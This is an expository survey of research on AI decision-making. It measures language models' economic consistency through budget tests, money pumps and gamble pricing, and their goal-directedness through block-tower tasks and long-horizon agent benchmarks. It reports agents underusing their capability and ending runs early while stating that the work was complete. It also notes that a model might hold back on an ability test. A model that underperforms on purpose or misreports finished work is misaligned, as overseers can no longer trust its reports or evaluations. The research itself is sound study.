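The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of budget choices satisfies GARP exactly when some utility function exists that all the choices maximise, and that this function can always be one that increases with the amount of either good. Andrews (2026) applies this result to AI systems in *Revealed Rationality*. A model whose choices satisfy GARP can't fail any other test of utility maximisation on the same data, because some utility function is known to fit them. Usually many functions fit, so passing doesn't show which one the agent has. Any policy fits some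 reward function if the reward may change with the situation, but an agent can fail GARP because the test requires each bundle to be worth the same to the agent at all prices.

GARP gives only a pass or a fail. To measure how badly an agent fails, economists often use the *critical cost efficiency index*, or CCEI, which Afriat also devised. It is the largest number e, between 0 and 1, for which the conflicts disappear when every budget shrinks to e times its size. In the shopping example, the conflict remains when the budgets shrink from 10 to 9, because the agent could still have bought the rejected bundle, which cost 8, with money to spare. At 8, the rejected bundle would have taken the whole budget, so neither purchase reveals a strict preference and the conflict disappears. The CCEI is therefore 8/10 = 0.8. As *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) interprets the index, the agent may be wasting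 up to 20% of its budget.

The worst conflict in the data determines the CCEI, however consistent the other choices are. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) describes several alternatives, including the Houtman-Maks index, which is the largest share of an agent's choices that are consistent with each other. In the example, that share is one half.

### The money-pump argument

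Philosophers and economists often argue that rationality requires consistency because an inconsistent agent can lose money for nothing. For example, an agent might own A and prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A trader offers it C in exchange for A and one cent, and the agent accepts because it prefers C to A. It then pays a cent to swap C for B, and another to swap B for A. The agent owns A again but is three cents poorer, and the trader can repeat the same trades.

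A trader could exploit the agent in the shop in the same way. The trader could buy (4, 2) for 8 at the first prices and sell it to the agent for 10 at the second, then buy (2, 4) for 8 at the second prices and sell it to the agent for 10 at the first. The trader would make 4 on sales of 20. One measure of inconsistency, the *money pump index*, is based on how much a trader could make this way. According to Andrews, researchers showed in 2025 that they could construct money pumps against language models.

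The main reply is that an agent can look ahead. If the agent with circular preferences knows all three offers in advance, it can reason backwards from the last. It would pay to trade B for A, so accepting B means ending up with A. It prefers C to A, so it should refuse the second offer and keep C. It therefore makes only the first trade and ends up with C, one cent poorer. The trader can't pump it, even though its preferences are still circular.

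The philosopher Johan Gustafsson defends the argument in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) with more elaborate series of offers, which he argues also exploit agents who plan ahead. Even if he is right, an agent's losses in the simple version do not measure its consistency alone. Two agents with the same circular preferences may lose different amounts because only one has the memory and foresight to see what the trader is doing.

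### Consistency and wealth in people

People vary a good deal in how consistent their choices are. Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, investigated whether this matters outside the laboratory. They gave 25 budgets each to 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. For each budget, participants divided points between two accounts with different exchange rates, knowing that only one account would pay out and that each was equally likely to be drawn. The average CCEI was 0.881, according to the 2013 working paper, so budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average to remove the conflicts.

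Households had more wealth when the person in charge of their finances made more consistent choices. Each additional standard deviation in that person's CCEI score was associated with 15–19% more wealth. The main analysis covered 517 households and controlled for income, education, occupation, age, sex and family structure. Also controlling for risk tolerance, conscientiousness or how long people expected to live hardly changed the association.

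The study's control for intelligence was weaker. It used the original three-question Cognitive Reflection Test, and scores on it correlated with the CCEI at only 0.193. Adding these scores to the analysis reduced the estimated effect of consistency by about 13%, but a three-question test is too noisy to remove the whole effect of ability. A short pattern-reasoning test didn't help, because participants' answers barely varied. The study is good evidence that consistency predicts wealth among people with similar incomes and education, but much weaker evidence that it does so among people of equal intelligence.

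Choi and colleagues attribute consistent choices to "decision-making ability" and list miscalculated payoffs among the causes of inconsistent ones. People over 65 scored about 5 percentage points lower on the CCEI than those under 35, and people with higher education scored nearly 3 points higher than those with little education. One would expect both differences if the CCEI partly reflects how well people handle the calculations.

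### GPT-3.5 and the wording of prices

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, budget tests of a kind economists had already run on children, monkeys, rats and pigeons. The model divided 100 points between two goods at 25 different sets of prices. The test had four versions, each with a different pair of goods: two accounts of which only one would pay out (the risk version), money now and money in a month, money for oneself and money for a stranger, and meat and tomatoes. They ran each version 100 times and gave the same tasks to 347 Americans.

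GPT-3.5 was more consistent than the people. Depending on the version, 81 to 95 of its 100 runs contained no GARP violations. The test could detect careless choices, since 99.9% of simulated shoppers who chose at random violated GARP.

The researchers then changed how they stated the prices, from "1 point = X units" to "Y points = 1 unit", but kept the budgets the same. Separately, they kept the original wording but offered a list of 11 options instead of a free choice. Both changes made GPT-3.5 much less consistent. People's scores fell too, but by less.

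| Average CCEI | People, original format | GPT-3.5, original format | GPT-3.5, reworded prices | GPT-3.5, list of options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Now or later | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Self or stranger | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat or tomatoes | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

GPT-3.5 also stopped responding sensibly to prices. In the original format, it almost always bought less of a good when its relative price rose, with correlations between −0.95 and −0.99. After the rewording, the correlations ranged from −0.50 to +0.27. The correlation was positive in the version about oneself and a stranger, where the model tended to buy slightly more of the more expensive good, like the agent in the shop.

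### Simple rules and bad arithmetic

Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 fell back on splitting the points equally when the format was unfamiliar, because "50-50 split" is a common phrase in its training text. This can't be the whole explanation, because an agent that always spends half its budget on each good is perfectly consistent. In the shop it would buy (5, 2.5) on the first trip and (2.5, 5) on the second. Each bundle would have cost 12.5 on the other trip, more than the agent had, so the two choices don't conflict. Equal spending is consistent at any prices because it maximises the product of the two quantities. GPT-3.5 must have mixed equal splits with other choices to score so badly.

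Following the rule takes almost no ability and can serve an agent's goal poorly. If the two goods are accounts with equal chances of paying out, and the agent wants the highest average payout, it should put everything into the cheaper one. At prices (1, 2), that earns an average of 5, while the equal split earns 3.75. An agent that splits equally therefore earns a quarter less than it could on average, but still has a CCEI of 1.

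Even in the original format, GPT-3.5 may have been following a rule nearly as simple. The utility functions that best fit its choices were almost the same for risky payouts, delayed payments, gifts and food, whereas people's varied much more. The model's functions imply that it spent about two-thirds of its points on one good when that good cost half as much as the other. A program with no preferences about meat or tomatoes would do the same if it divided its points in proportion to the two exchange rates in the prompt.

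A tester can catch some trivial rules by demanding more than consistency. Always putting every point into the first account satisfies GARP, and 29 of Choi and colleagues' participants did almost exactly this with one account or the other. But this rule often means paying more for the same chance of a payout. To detect this, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each choice, with the two accounts swapped, and recalculated the CCEI for all 50 choices. The average CCEI fell from 0.881 to 0.733. The equal split also passes this test, because it treats the accounts alike.

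An agent with a clear aim can fail the consistency test that these rules pass. Suppose an agent wants as many items as possible and doesn't care which good they are. It has 10 points, and the two goods cost 1 and 2 points per item, so it should buy ten of the cheaper good. But it multiplies its points by the price instead of dividing, so it chooses the more expensive good, expecting 20 items, and gets 5. When the prices are swapped, it makes the same mistake with the other good. Its two purchases are (0, 5) and (5, 0), and each time the bundle it bought at the other prices would have cost only half its budget. Its CCEI is therefore 0.5, although it chose correctly given what it had calculated.

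The same agent would score 1 if the prompt stated prices as units per point, because then multiplying is correct. Chen and colleagues' rewording could therefore have lowered GPT-3.5's score through arithmetic errors alone. A tester could check this by asking the model how many units a given number of points buys in the new wording. Chen and colleagues asked similar comprehension questions in the original wording, and GPT-3.5 answered them all correctly. If a model also answered correctly in the new wording but still chose inconsistently, arithmetic errors would be a less likely explanation.

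### Testing ability and choice side by side

*Rationality Report Cards* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) made it easier to look for the source of a failure. Its test battery, STEER, divides economic rationality into 64 elements and has multiple-choice questions for 49 of them. Unlike a budget test, STEER has one right answer to each question, usually the one that follows from maximising expected utility. Some of these answers also assume that the agent should be risk-neutral.

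Raman and colleagues group arithmetic, optimisation, probability, logic and reasoning about other people's beliefs under "foundations". But they define every element as an ability, including having consistent preferences. For separating capability from its use, the elements fall roughly into three groups.

| Mainly ability | Mainly choice | Both |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and multiplying | Transitive preferences | Choosing the option with the highest expected utility |
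| Finding the largest value | Keeping a preference when a third option appears | Choosing the best response to an opponent's move |
| Updating a probability on new evidence | Ignoring money already spent | Ruling out moves that are never worth making |
| Judging whether a conclusion follows | Valuing an object the same whether or not one owns it | Planning backwards from the end of a game |
| Calculating expected utility | Keeping the same preferences over time | Choosing the right kind of auction |

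Raman and colleagues tested 14 models. GPT-4 Turbo did best, answering 64% of the questions correctly. On the foundations, its score was about three-quarters of the way from guessing to perfect, but it did no better than guessing on the hardest questions, many of which were about games. A diagram links each element to the simpler ones it depends on, so a tester can see whether a model that chooses badly also lacks those simpler skills. Models almost always did worse on the complex elements than on their prerequisites. Even an agent that used its abilities perfectly would show this pattern, because a task with several steps gives more opportunities for error.

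Asking a model to explain its reasoning sometimes had a large effect. The *certainty effect* is a tendency to give a sure gain more weight than its value justifies, which makes people's choices between gambles inconsistent. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, GPT-4 Turbo's score for avoiding it rose from 0.08 to 0.51 when the prompt asked for an explanation. The model's weights were the same, so the lower score understated what it could do. But writing out an explanation also lets a model work through intermediate steps that it may be unable to do otherwise, and the gain may partly reflect this extra capacity.

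### Results for newer models

*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) repeated the GPT-3.5 study's risk and sharing tasks with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The small models became less consistent when they had to choose from a list, and when all 25 decisions came in one prompt instead of one at a time, but the two large models did not. Therefore, not all language models have the sensitivity to format that Chen and colleagues found.

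Studies disagree on whether giving a model a persona makes its choices less consistent. Wang and colleagues found that giving a model an identity such as an occupation changed its preferences but not its consistency. Andrews reports a 2025 study by Wen in which assigning personas such as "economist" and "biotechnology expert" made choices substantially less consistent with GARP. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes more generally that results of this kind depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject of the choices.

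Small changes in presentation also affect how models choose between gambles. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) tested ten Llama models and found a few failures of transitivity, most often when the prompt gave the chances of winning as percentages. All of the failures came from models with extra training to chat or follow instructions, rather than from base models.

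Models are less consistent about moral questions than GPT-3.5 was about budgets. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024) compared the answers of 39 models with randomly generated answers, and only seven models were more consistent than 95% of the random sets. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) gave five newer models 12 sets of moral dilemmas each. In 36 of the 60 cases, a single ranking of moral principles fitted the model's choices. Only 8 cases passed a stricter test, which also required the model to follow that ranking at least 90% of the time in each comparison. Only GPT-5.2 did well on the stricter test, and no model passed even the weaker one on all 12 sets. The severity of the dilemma and the order of presentation both affected the results.

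Because language models choose their words partly at random, some conflicts between answers may be noise around a stable ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested this possibility with a stricter form of transitivity. Under this condition, a model that picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. Every model in the study violated it on every dataset, by more than independent noise around one ranking could explain.

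The title suggests another explanation, that a model draws on several rankings. Each answer might then be sensible under the ranking that produced it, and testing the answers together would mean treating several decision makers as one. For a similar reason, Andrews recommends giving the model a fixed role within each batch of questions, but still counts it as a failure when rephrasing alone changes the model's choices.

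### Choosing one gamble and pricing another higher

In the 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people often choose a gamble with a good chance of a modest prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, but then ask a higher selling price for the gamble they rejected. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* describes a preregistered test for the same pattern in Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The test used 28 pairs of gambles, with a separate session for each choice and each price so that the models could not see their earlier answers.

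If c is the share of answers that choose the safer gamble, and v is the probability that the model prices the safer gamble higher, then choice and price disagree at a rate of

c × (1 − v) + (1 − c) × v.

For example, a model that chooses the safer gamble 80% of the time but prices it higher only 35% of the time has a disagreement rate of 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.59. Choosing and pricing by coin toss would give a rate of 0.5, so a high rate alone could come from randomness. But however one pairs this model's choices with its prices, at least 80% − 35% = 45% of the pairs must disagree.

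With the least reasoning, the four models' choices and prices disagreed 48.4% of the time on average, and the minimum was 34.2%. With the most reasoning, the average fell to 30.7% and the minimum to 27.1%. Most of the disagreements were in the direction that Lichtenstein and Slovic found in people. The experiment is one person's work in progress, but its design rules out some obvious explanations. The models were rarely inconsistent when one gamble was plainly better than the other, so they could compare gambles. Models at this level can surely also multiply a prize by its probability, so poor arithmetic is unlikely to have caused the remaining disagreements. The models may instead have given more weight to the probability when choosing and to the prize when setting a price.

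The fall from 48.4% to 30.7% is also evidence that consistency isn't independent of capability, since more computation made the models more consistent. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) likewise found that models that reasoned before answering obeyed transitivity and other axioms of expected utility more often than models that didn't, across several families and sizes. Reasoning might lead a model to use a skill it already has, such as calculating expected values, or it might give the model working space it otherwise lacks. These experiments can't distinguish between the two explanations.

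### Consistency with the agent's own beliefs

Another kind of test compares a model's choices with its stated beliefs. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models estimated their chance of completing a task and then decided whether to accept a contract for it. A model whose goal is to make money should accept when its estimate is above some threshold and otherwise decline. The threshold may differ between models, because some may accept more risk of a loss. All the models' decisions fit a threshold quite closely.

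A model with very inaccurate estimates could pass this test, because even its decisions to accept the wrong contracts would follow from its beliefs. The test therefore separates bad choices from bad beliefs, which comparing profits would not do. It works only if the model acts on the probabilities it states. In a 2026 study that Andrews reviews, Yamin and colleagues found that models' stated probabilities did not fully explain their decisions. Either the models disregarded their beliefs when they chose, or the probabilities they stated did not accurately reflect those beliefs.

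## Measuring how much of its capability an agent uses

An agent can be consistently careless, so a consistency test may not reveal that it did less than it could. Detecting this requires comparing what the agent achieved with an estimate of what it could have achieved. Researchers have tried to make this comparison for language models, calling the property they measure goal-directedness. An earlier measure with the same name did not estimate ability separately.

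### Predicting behaviour from a goal

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines how goal-directed an agent is, with respect to a given goal, as how much assuming the agent has that goal helps to predict its behaviour. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps to predict what it will do.

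Their main example is a mouse with a piece of cheese either to its left or to its right. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The assumption that it wants cheese doesn't tell us how good it is at getting it, so MacDermott and colleagues consider a whole family of predictions. In each of them, the probability of an action a is proportional to

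e^(β × EU(a)),

where EU(a) is the expected utility of the action and β is what they call the rationality parameter. If β is 0, the mouse moves at random, and as β grows it makes fewer mistakes. The value that best predicts this mouse is β = ln 2, because 2/(2 + 0.5) = 0.8.

The score is the average logarithm of the probability that this best prediction gives to the mouse's actual moves, minus the same figure for a coin toss:

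(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and so does a mouse that always runs away from it. A mouse that moves at random scores 0. The avoiding mouse's high score makes sense for the same reason that an agent getting every answer wrong on a long true-or-false test probably knows the answers.

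However, the measure does not separate an agent's ability from its use of that ability. Suppose two mice each reach the cheese 80% of the time. One has a poor sense of smell but always follows it. The other can smell exactly where the cheese is but wanders off one time in five. Both score 0.19, although only the second fails to use an ability it has. Everitt worked on both this measure and the later one. He and his colleagues, like Rajcic and Søgaard, object that measures of this kind equate goal-directedness with performance.

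MacDermott and colleagues' experiments show the same dependence on performance. They scored agents that had to cross a small grid without falling off a cliff, and varied how often each agent acted at random. Agents that acted at random more often scored lower. An agent that made the same errors because it couldn't plan the route would get the same score. Even among agents that acted perfectly, the score was lower when the goal was easier to reach, since success on an easy task is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for the goal.

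A tester could fix the measure in the case of the two mice by treating what each mouse smells, instead of where the cheese is, as the information behind its decision. The mouse with the poor nose then scores 0.69 because it always follows its nose, while the wandering mouse still scores 0.19. But the tester must then know how good each nose is, which means measuring ability separately. The fix also works only for errors caused by missing information. A language model may have every fact it needs in the prompt and still be unable to work out what to do, and its errors would look like a lack of direction.

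### Dividing by what the agent could have achieved

Everitt and colleagues build the estimate of ability into the formula. They define an agent's goal-directedness on a task as

(actual return − random return) / (full-use return − random return).

- The actual return is what the agent earns on average.
- The random return is what an agent would earn by choosing its actions at random.
- The full-use return is the most that an agent with the same relevant abilities could earn on average.

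An agent scores 0 if it does only as well as chance and 1 if it does as well as its abilities allow. A negative score means it does worse than chance, and a score above 1 means the tester has underestimated its abilities.

In one of their tasks, the agent has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm high, so two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15.0 cm on average. With four blocks to choose from, an agent that always found the two tallest would average 17.0 cm. Suppose there are two new agents, A and B, and this time A has the unused ability.

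| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Random return | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Full-use return | 16.8 | 16.0 |
| Actual return | 16.2 | 16.0 |
| Goal-directedness | 1.2/1.8 = 0.67 | 1.0/1.0 = 1 |

Agent B is worse at measuring blocks than agent A and builds a lower tower, but it uses all the capability it has, so it ranks higher on goal-directedness.

The score depends heavily on the estimate of ability. If a tester puts agent A's full-use return at 16.5 cm instead of 16.8 cm, the agent's score rises to 1.2/1.5 = 0.8. An error of 3 millimetres is less than 2% of the tower's height, but it changes the score this much because the formula divides by a gap of only 1.8 cm. The problem is worse with three blocks, because even a perfect builder would average 16.25 cm, just 1.25 cm better than chance.

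### Estimating ability from the parts of a task

To estimate the full-use return, Everitt and colleagues split each task into subtasks and test the model on them one at a time. Their four tasks all involve three, four or five blocks in a simulated world that the model controls through text commands.

| Task | What the model has to do | Subtasks tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest tower from two of them | Estimating the height of a block |
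| Cognitive effort | Divide all the blocks, whose heights it knows, into two towers so that the lower one is as high as possible | Listing arrangements, working out their heights, picking the best |
| Plan and execute | Do the same, but also build the towers | The same three, and building a given pair of towers |
| Combined | Do the same without knowing the heights in advance | All five |

Height measurements are noisy, with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height, and the model may repeat them without limit. An agent that measures a 9.0 cm block and an 8.5 cm block once each will get their order wrong about 34% of the time. If it averages nine measurements of each, it will be wrong about 11% of the time.

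A simulation then combines the results of the subtasks. For information gathering, it takes the true block heights from one of the model's actual runs and adds to each an error that the model made when its only task was to estimate heights. Suppose the blocks are 9.0, 8.0, 7.5 and 6.0 cm high and the errors drawn are +0.2, −0.5, +0.3 and 0 cm. The heights then appear to be 9.2, 7.5, 7.8 and 6.0 cm. The simulation stacks the two blocks that appear tallest, and their true heights add up to 16.5 cm, compared with 17.0 cm for the best possible tower. The average height of 10,000 such towers is the full-use return.

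For cognitive effort, the simulation samples the number of arrangements that the model managed to list in a subtask and generates that many at random. It adds an error to the height of each and chooses the one that looks best. It then moves blocks to the wrong tower as often as the model did when it only had to pick the best arrangement. In tasks that involve building, it adds the model's building errors in the same way. Everitt and colleagues made these tasks harder by replacing 20% of the model's actions with random ones and adding an irrelevant Wikipedia passage to 20% of the replies.

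### What the 2025 experiments found

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. The oldest was GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the newest included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model attempted every task and subtask 30 times, with different random blocks each time.

Most of the models fell short of their estimated ability on at least some tasks, especially those that required measuring. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking them. This is an example of the knowing-doing gap, in which a model works out the right action but doesn't take it.

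The models' goal-directedness scores did not always match their performance. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close to the best their abilities allowed. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o could build a given pair of towers almost without error but did no better than the other models on the full task, so they scored lower on goal-directedness.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. With some exceptions among the Gemini models, they also ranked similarly on two other measures: how persistently a model rebuilt a 15-block tower that kept falling down, and how many readings it took when its only task was to estimate a height. Everitt and colleagues conclude that goal-directedness is to some extent a stable property of a model. The six similar rankings are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because the tasks take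 place in the same world of blocks and share several subtasks. The researchers say the measure needs testing on hundreds of tasks in tens of domains.

On the information-gathering task, telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers but did not bring it up to its estimated ability. Telling it that its answer didn't matter made its towers worse. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, found a similar asymmetry when they tried ten such messages on five models, including GPT-4o. Messages that called a task meaningless or futile reliably reduced effort and performance, while offers of money, threats and appeals to purpose had mixed effects. Another language model graded the answers, so some of the difference may reflect how much effort the answers appeared to show. Even so, a model that does worse when told not to bother must have been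 able to do better. When encouragement doesn't improve a model's performance, the model may be at its limit or may not respond to encouragement.

Long conversations can also make language models less accurate, and a full task takes a longer conversation than a subtask. To check whether this explained the shortfall, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the subtasks in a single conversation, asking for the height of each block in turn and then the height of the tower. The models generally did better this way than when they organised the same work themselves, so conversation length did not fully explain the shortfall. Gemini 1.5 Flash was a partial exception, and the researchers did not run this check on the OpenAI and Anthropic models.

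These results describe models that are now well out of date, and the test may be too easy for their successors. The forum thread *GDM paper* puts Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 above 95% and GPT-4 above 70%, and concludes that the test can't show whether future models are more goal-directed. Everitt and colleagues also tried reasoning models, but these often made up the simulated world's responses themselves, which prevented systematic testing.

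### When the ability test is fair

The method assumes that models use their abilities more fully on a short subtask than on the whole task. Everitt and colleagues argue that their results support this, because the models' shortfall on the whole task was larger than the longer conversation explains. This is good evidence that the models tried harder on the subtasks, but it doesn't show that they did their best on them.

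The models may not have used their full capability in the subtasks. Everitt and colleagues use the number of readings a model takes in the height-estimation subtask as a separate measure of its goal-directedness. If that number reflects the model's effort, the same subtask can't also show the most the model can do. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Flash took three readings of a block and submitted their average, although there was no limit on readings. For an 8 cm block, the average of three readings has a typical error of about 0.46 cm, compared with 0.15 cm for thirty. The simulation would treat the larger error as the limit of the model's ability. A full score of 1 therefore means that an agent was as careful in the whole task as in the subtasks, even if it was careless in both.

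The simulation can also underestimate a model's actual return. The model might engage more with the larger task, or detect a mistake in one step while working on the next. Its score could then exceed 1 without any error in the arithmetic.

The method also assumes that the model understands how the subtasks fit together, since otherwise it may fail through bad planning. Everitt and colleagues read the records of the runs and found that the models nearly always had the right approach, such as measuring the blocks before choosing among them. In the three tasks with two towers, though, all the models needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best, so the instructions told them that the problem effectively required checking every arrangement. The hint made the test a fairer measure of effort, but the scores don't show whether the models would have looked for a better arrangement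 without it.

Another assumption is that the goal in the prompt is the model's only goal. Developers may also have trained the model to give short answers and finish quickly, which conflicts with taking dozens of readings. Everitt and colleagues compare this to an animal that pursues food while conserving energy. Their score is still a valid measure of how far a model pursues the stated goal, but it is a less reliable measure of rationality, because a model that stops early to save time may be sensibly balancing two goals. A tester could reduce this doubt by telling the model how much each reading counts against it.

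Small details of a test can make a model look less able than it is. The instructions for listing arrangements asked for all the ways of arranging the blocks "into towers" but did not say there had to be exactly two. Gemini 1.5 Pro found all seven ways of dividing four blocks into two towers, then submitted an arrangement with three. When the program rejected it, the model concluded that only two were allowed. The misunderstanding did no harm in that case, but a model that misreads a subtask from the start would get too low an estimate of its ability and hence too high a score for goal-directedness. A model may also hold back on the ability test, which would distort the score in the same way. The results leave out runs in which a model failed to finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually about 100. This occasionally happened with the smaller models, and leaving those runs out may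 have hidden some of their worst failures.

A fair ability test should use the same format and tools as the full task and make clear to the model that full effort is worthwhile. It should also give the model several chances, because a single poor result can come from a misunderstanding. Even then, the result is only a lower bound on the model's ability.

### The skill of putting the parts together

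Everitt and colleagues attribute any remaining gap between the simulated and the actual return to a lack of goal-directedness. But a model might do well on every subtask and still be unable to combine them. The score would then count the lack of an untested ability as a failure to use the abilities the model has.

In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on single operations on lists and other data structures, such as inserting a 4 at a given place in the list 1, 2, 3, and on tasks that chained several operations together. The hardest tasks required the model to work along separate branches and then merge the results. The model performed the single steps almost perfectly, but its accuracy on the longer combined problems fell to nearly zero. A simulation based on the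 single steps would predict near-perfect results, so Everitt and colleagues' formula would give the model a score close to 0 and make it look as if it had hardly tried.

Extra practice on the single steps barely helped, while practice on combined problems helped a great deal. *OMEGA* (2025) describes the same pattern in mathematics. After training, models often scored above 69% on each of two skills, but in almost all cases they failed on problems that required both. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on chains of two problems raised a small model's accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69%. Models therefore seem able to learn to combine skills, just as they learn other skills. The results conflict on whether they need to see worked examples first. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning improved this ability only in models that had already seen some worked examples of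 combining skills, whereas earlier research had found that it could teach the ability without them.

Separate subtasks may also fail to test whether a model can work accurately for a long time. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects an error, it will complete t steps without a mistake with probability p^t. At 99% accuracy per step, it has only a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. The simulation by Everitt and colleagues partly accounts for this by drawing a separate error for each part. It does not account for one error making the next more likely, an effect that Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*.

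Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, named one word per turn, and asked them to keep a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. The largest model, Qwen3-32B, was almost perfect on the first turn, but the chance that it had made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. When the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns, the models made more errors of their own. Reasoning models did not have this problem, so the objection may apply less to them than to the models that Everitt and colleagues tested.

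The strength of the objection depends on which shortfall it is meant to explain, and it explains the missing measurements poorly. A second reading of a block takes the same command as the first, and the models took more readings when measuring was their only task. The Gemini models could also keep track of several heights over a conversation and use them to choose a tower, because they did so when the researchers led them through the steps. They failed to measure carefully without a separate request for each block. If that is also counted as a missing skill, no difference remains between having an ability and using it.

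The objection is stronger for GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. They built specified towers almost perfectly, but were no better than other models when they also had to plan the towers. Nobody led them through the whole task one step at a time, so it remains possible that they couldn't keep track of a plan while building. Repeating the step-by-step test with them would help to answer this, because good towers would show that they can at least carry results from one step to the next.

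A tester could also offer the model a larger reward for a good tower without advising it on how to build one. If the model then did better, it already had the ability. If it did no better, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model might lack the ability or the reward might not motivate it. Telling the model to measure each block ten times would be a weaker test, because the instruction would supply part of the plan.

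### Comparing attempts at the same task

Another answer to the objection is to estimate ability from a model's better attempts at the whole task, rather than from its performance on the parts. If the model sometimes does much better than usual, those attempts already reflect whatever skill is needed to combine the parts.

The results in *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) allow a comparison of this kind for newer models, although the paper does not use Everitt and colleagues' formula. Zheng, Chen and colleagues analysed 665 runs of seven models on AutoLab, a set of research-engineering tasks with time limits of 2 to 12 hours, and 724 runs on FrontierSWE, a set of software tasks with a 20-hour limit. In both, an agent can submit its work repeatedly and only its best submission counts, so continuing to work cannot lower its score.

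Most agents stopped early anyway. On AutoLab, the agent itself ended 66% of the runs, typically after about a third of the available time.

| Model | Runs ended by the agent | Share of time used (median) | Rank by gain per unit of time allowed | Rank by gain per unit of time worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53% | 95% | 1 | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 38% | 100% | 2 | 6 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 63% | 68% | 3 | 4 |
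| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72% | 64% | 4 | 3 |
| LongCat-2.0 | 51% | 99% | 5 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87% | 21% | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 21% | 7 | 2 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 improved fastest while they worked but gained least from the time allowed. Their speed is partly due to stopping early, since progress is usually quickest at the start. But they still ranked first and third for speed when Zheng and colleagues compared all the models over the same early stretch. The researchers recommend that benchmarks report how long a model works separately from how well it works.

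To test whether the agents had stopped because they had nothing left to gain, the researchers compared each run that ended early with other runs by the same model on the same task. These runs had about the same score at that moment but continued. By the deadline, they had gained another 4.8 points out of 100 on AutoLab and 7.2 on FrontierSWE. Starting a new run whenever an agent stopped, and keeping the best result, would have added 4.4 points on AutoLab and 3.5 on FrontierSWE within the original time limits.

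This is better evidence of unused capability than the block towers provide, because it compares whole attempts by the same model. It is not conclusive, because an agent that stopped may have run out of ideas while the same model still had one in another attempt. Neither benchmark has data on what happens when a stopped agent is made to continue. Zheng and colleagues mention another experiment that made agents continue in three selected runs, which raised the scores by 7% to 25%.

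The agents' reasons for stopping are also uncertain. They tended to stop just after submitting something, whether or not it had improved their score. In 87% of the AutoLab runs that an agent ended, it said in its last message that the work was complete, and it mentioned time in only 3% of those messages. If the agents believed that no improvement was possible, their mistake was partly one of belief. It would still be a mistake, because the goal of these tasks is the best result an agent can get, and they have no natural end point.

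*Compiled Agency* (2026) describes similar behaviour in agents that write programs to play games. When results were still improving, each model tended to stop after its own typical amount of work. For most models, the last test before stopping usually repeated an earlier test on an unchanged program, so it could reveal little. The model Astra was an exception, because it revised and retested its program whenever the program failed a final check.

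Researchers disagree about what to call this kind of failure. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents had to turn their own skills into cheap programs within a fixed budget, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite often declared the task complete early in the run. The study describes managing a budget as a capability that some agents lack. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) gives some reason to count part of the failure as poor use of capability instead. In a standard set-up, Gemini 2.5 Pro opened fewer than one web page for every ten questions, and its accuracy never rose above 31%, however many searches and page visits it was allowed. The same model, without retraining, reached 37% in a set-up that took account of the remaining budget, and it could evidently open web pages in both. But the new set-up also helped it check its answers, so some of the gain may have come from added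 ability.

### Tasks that any model can do

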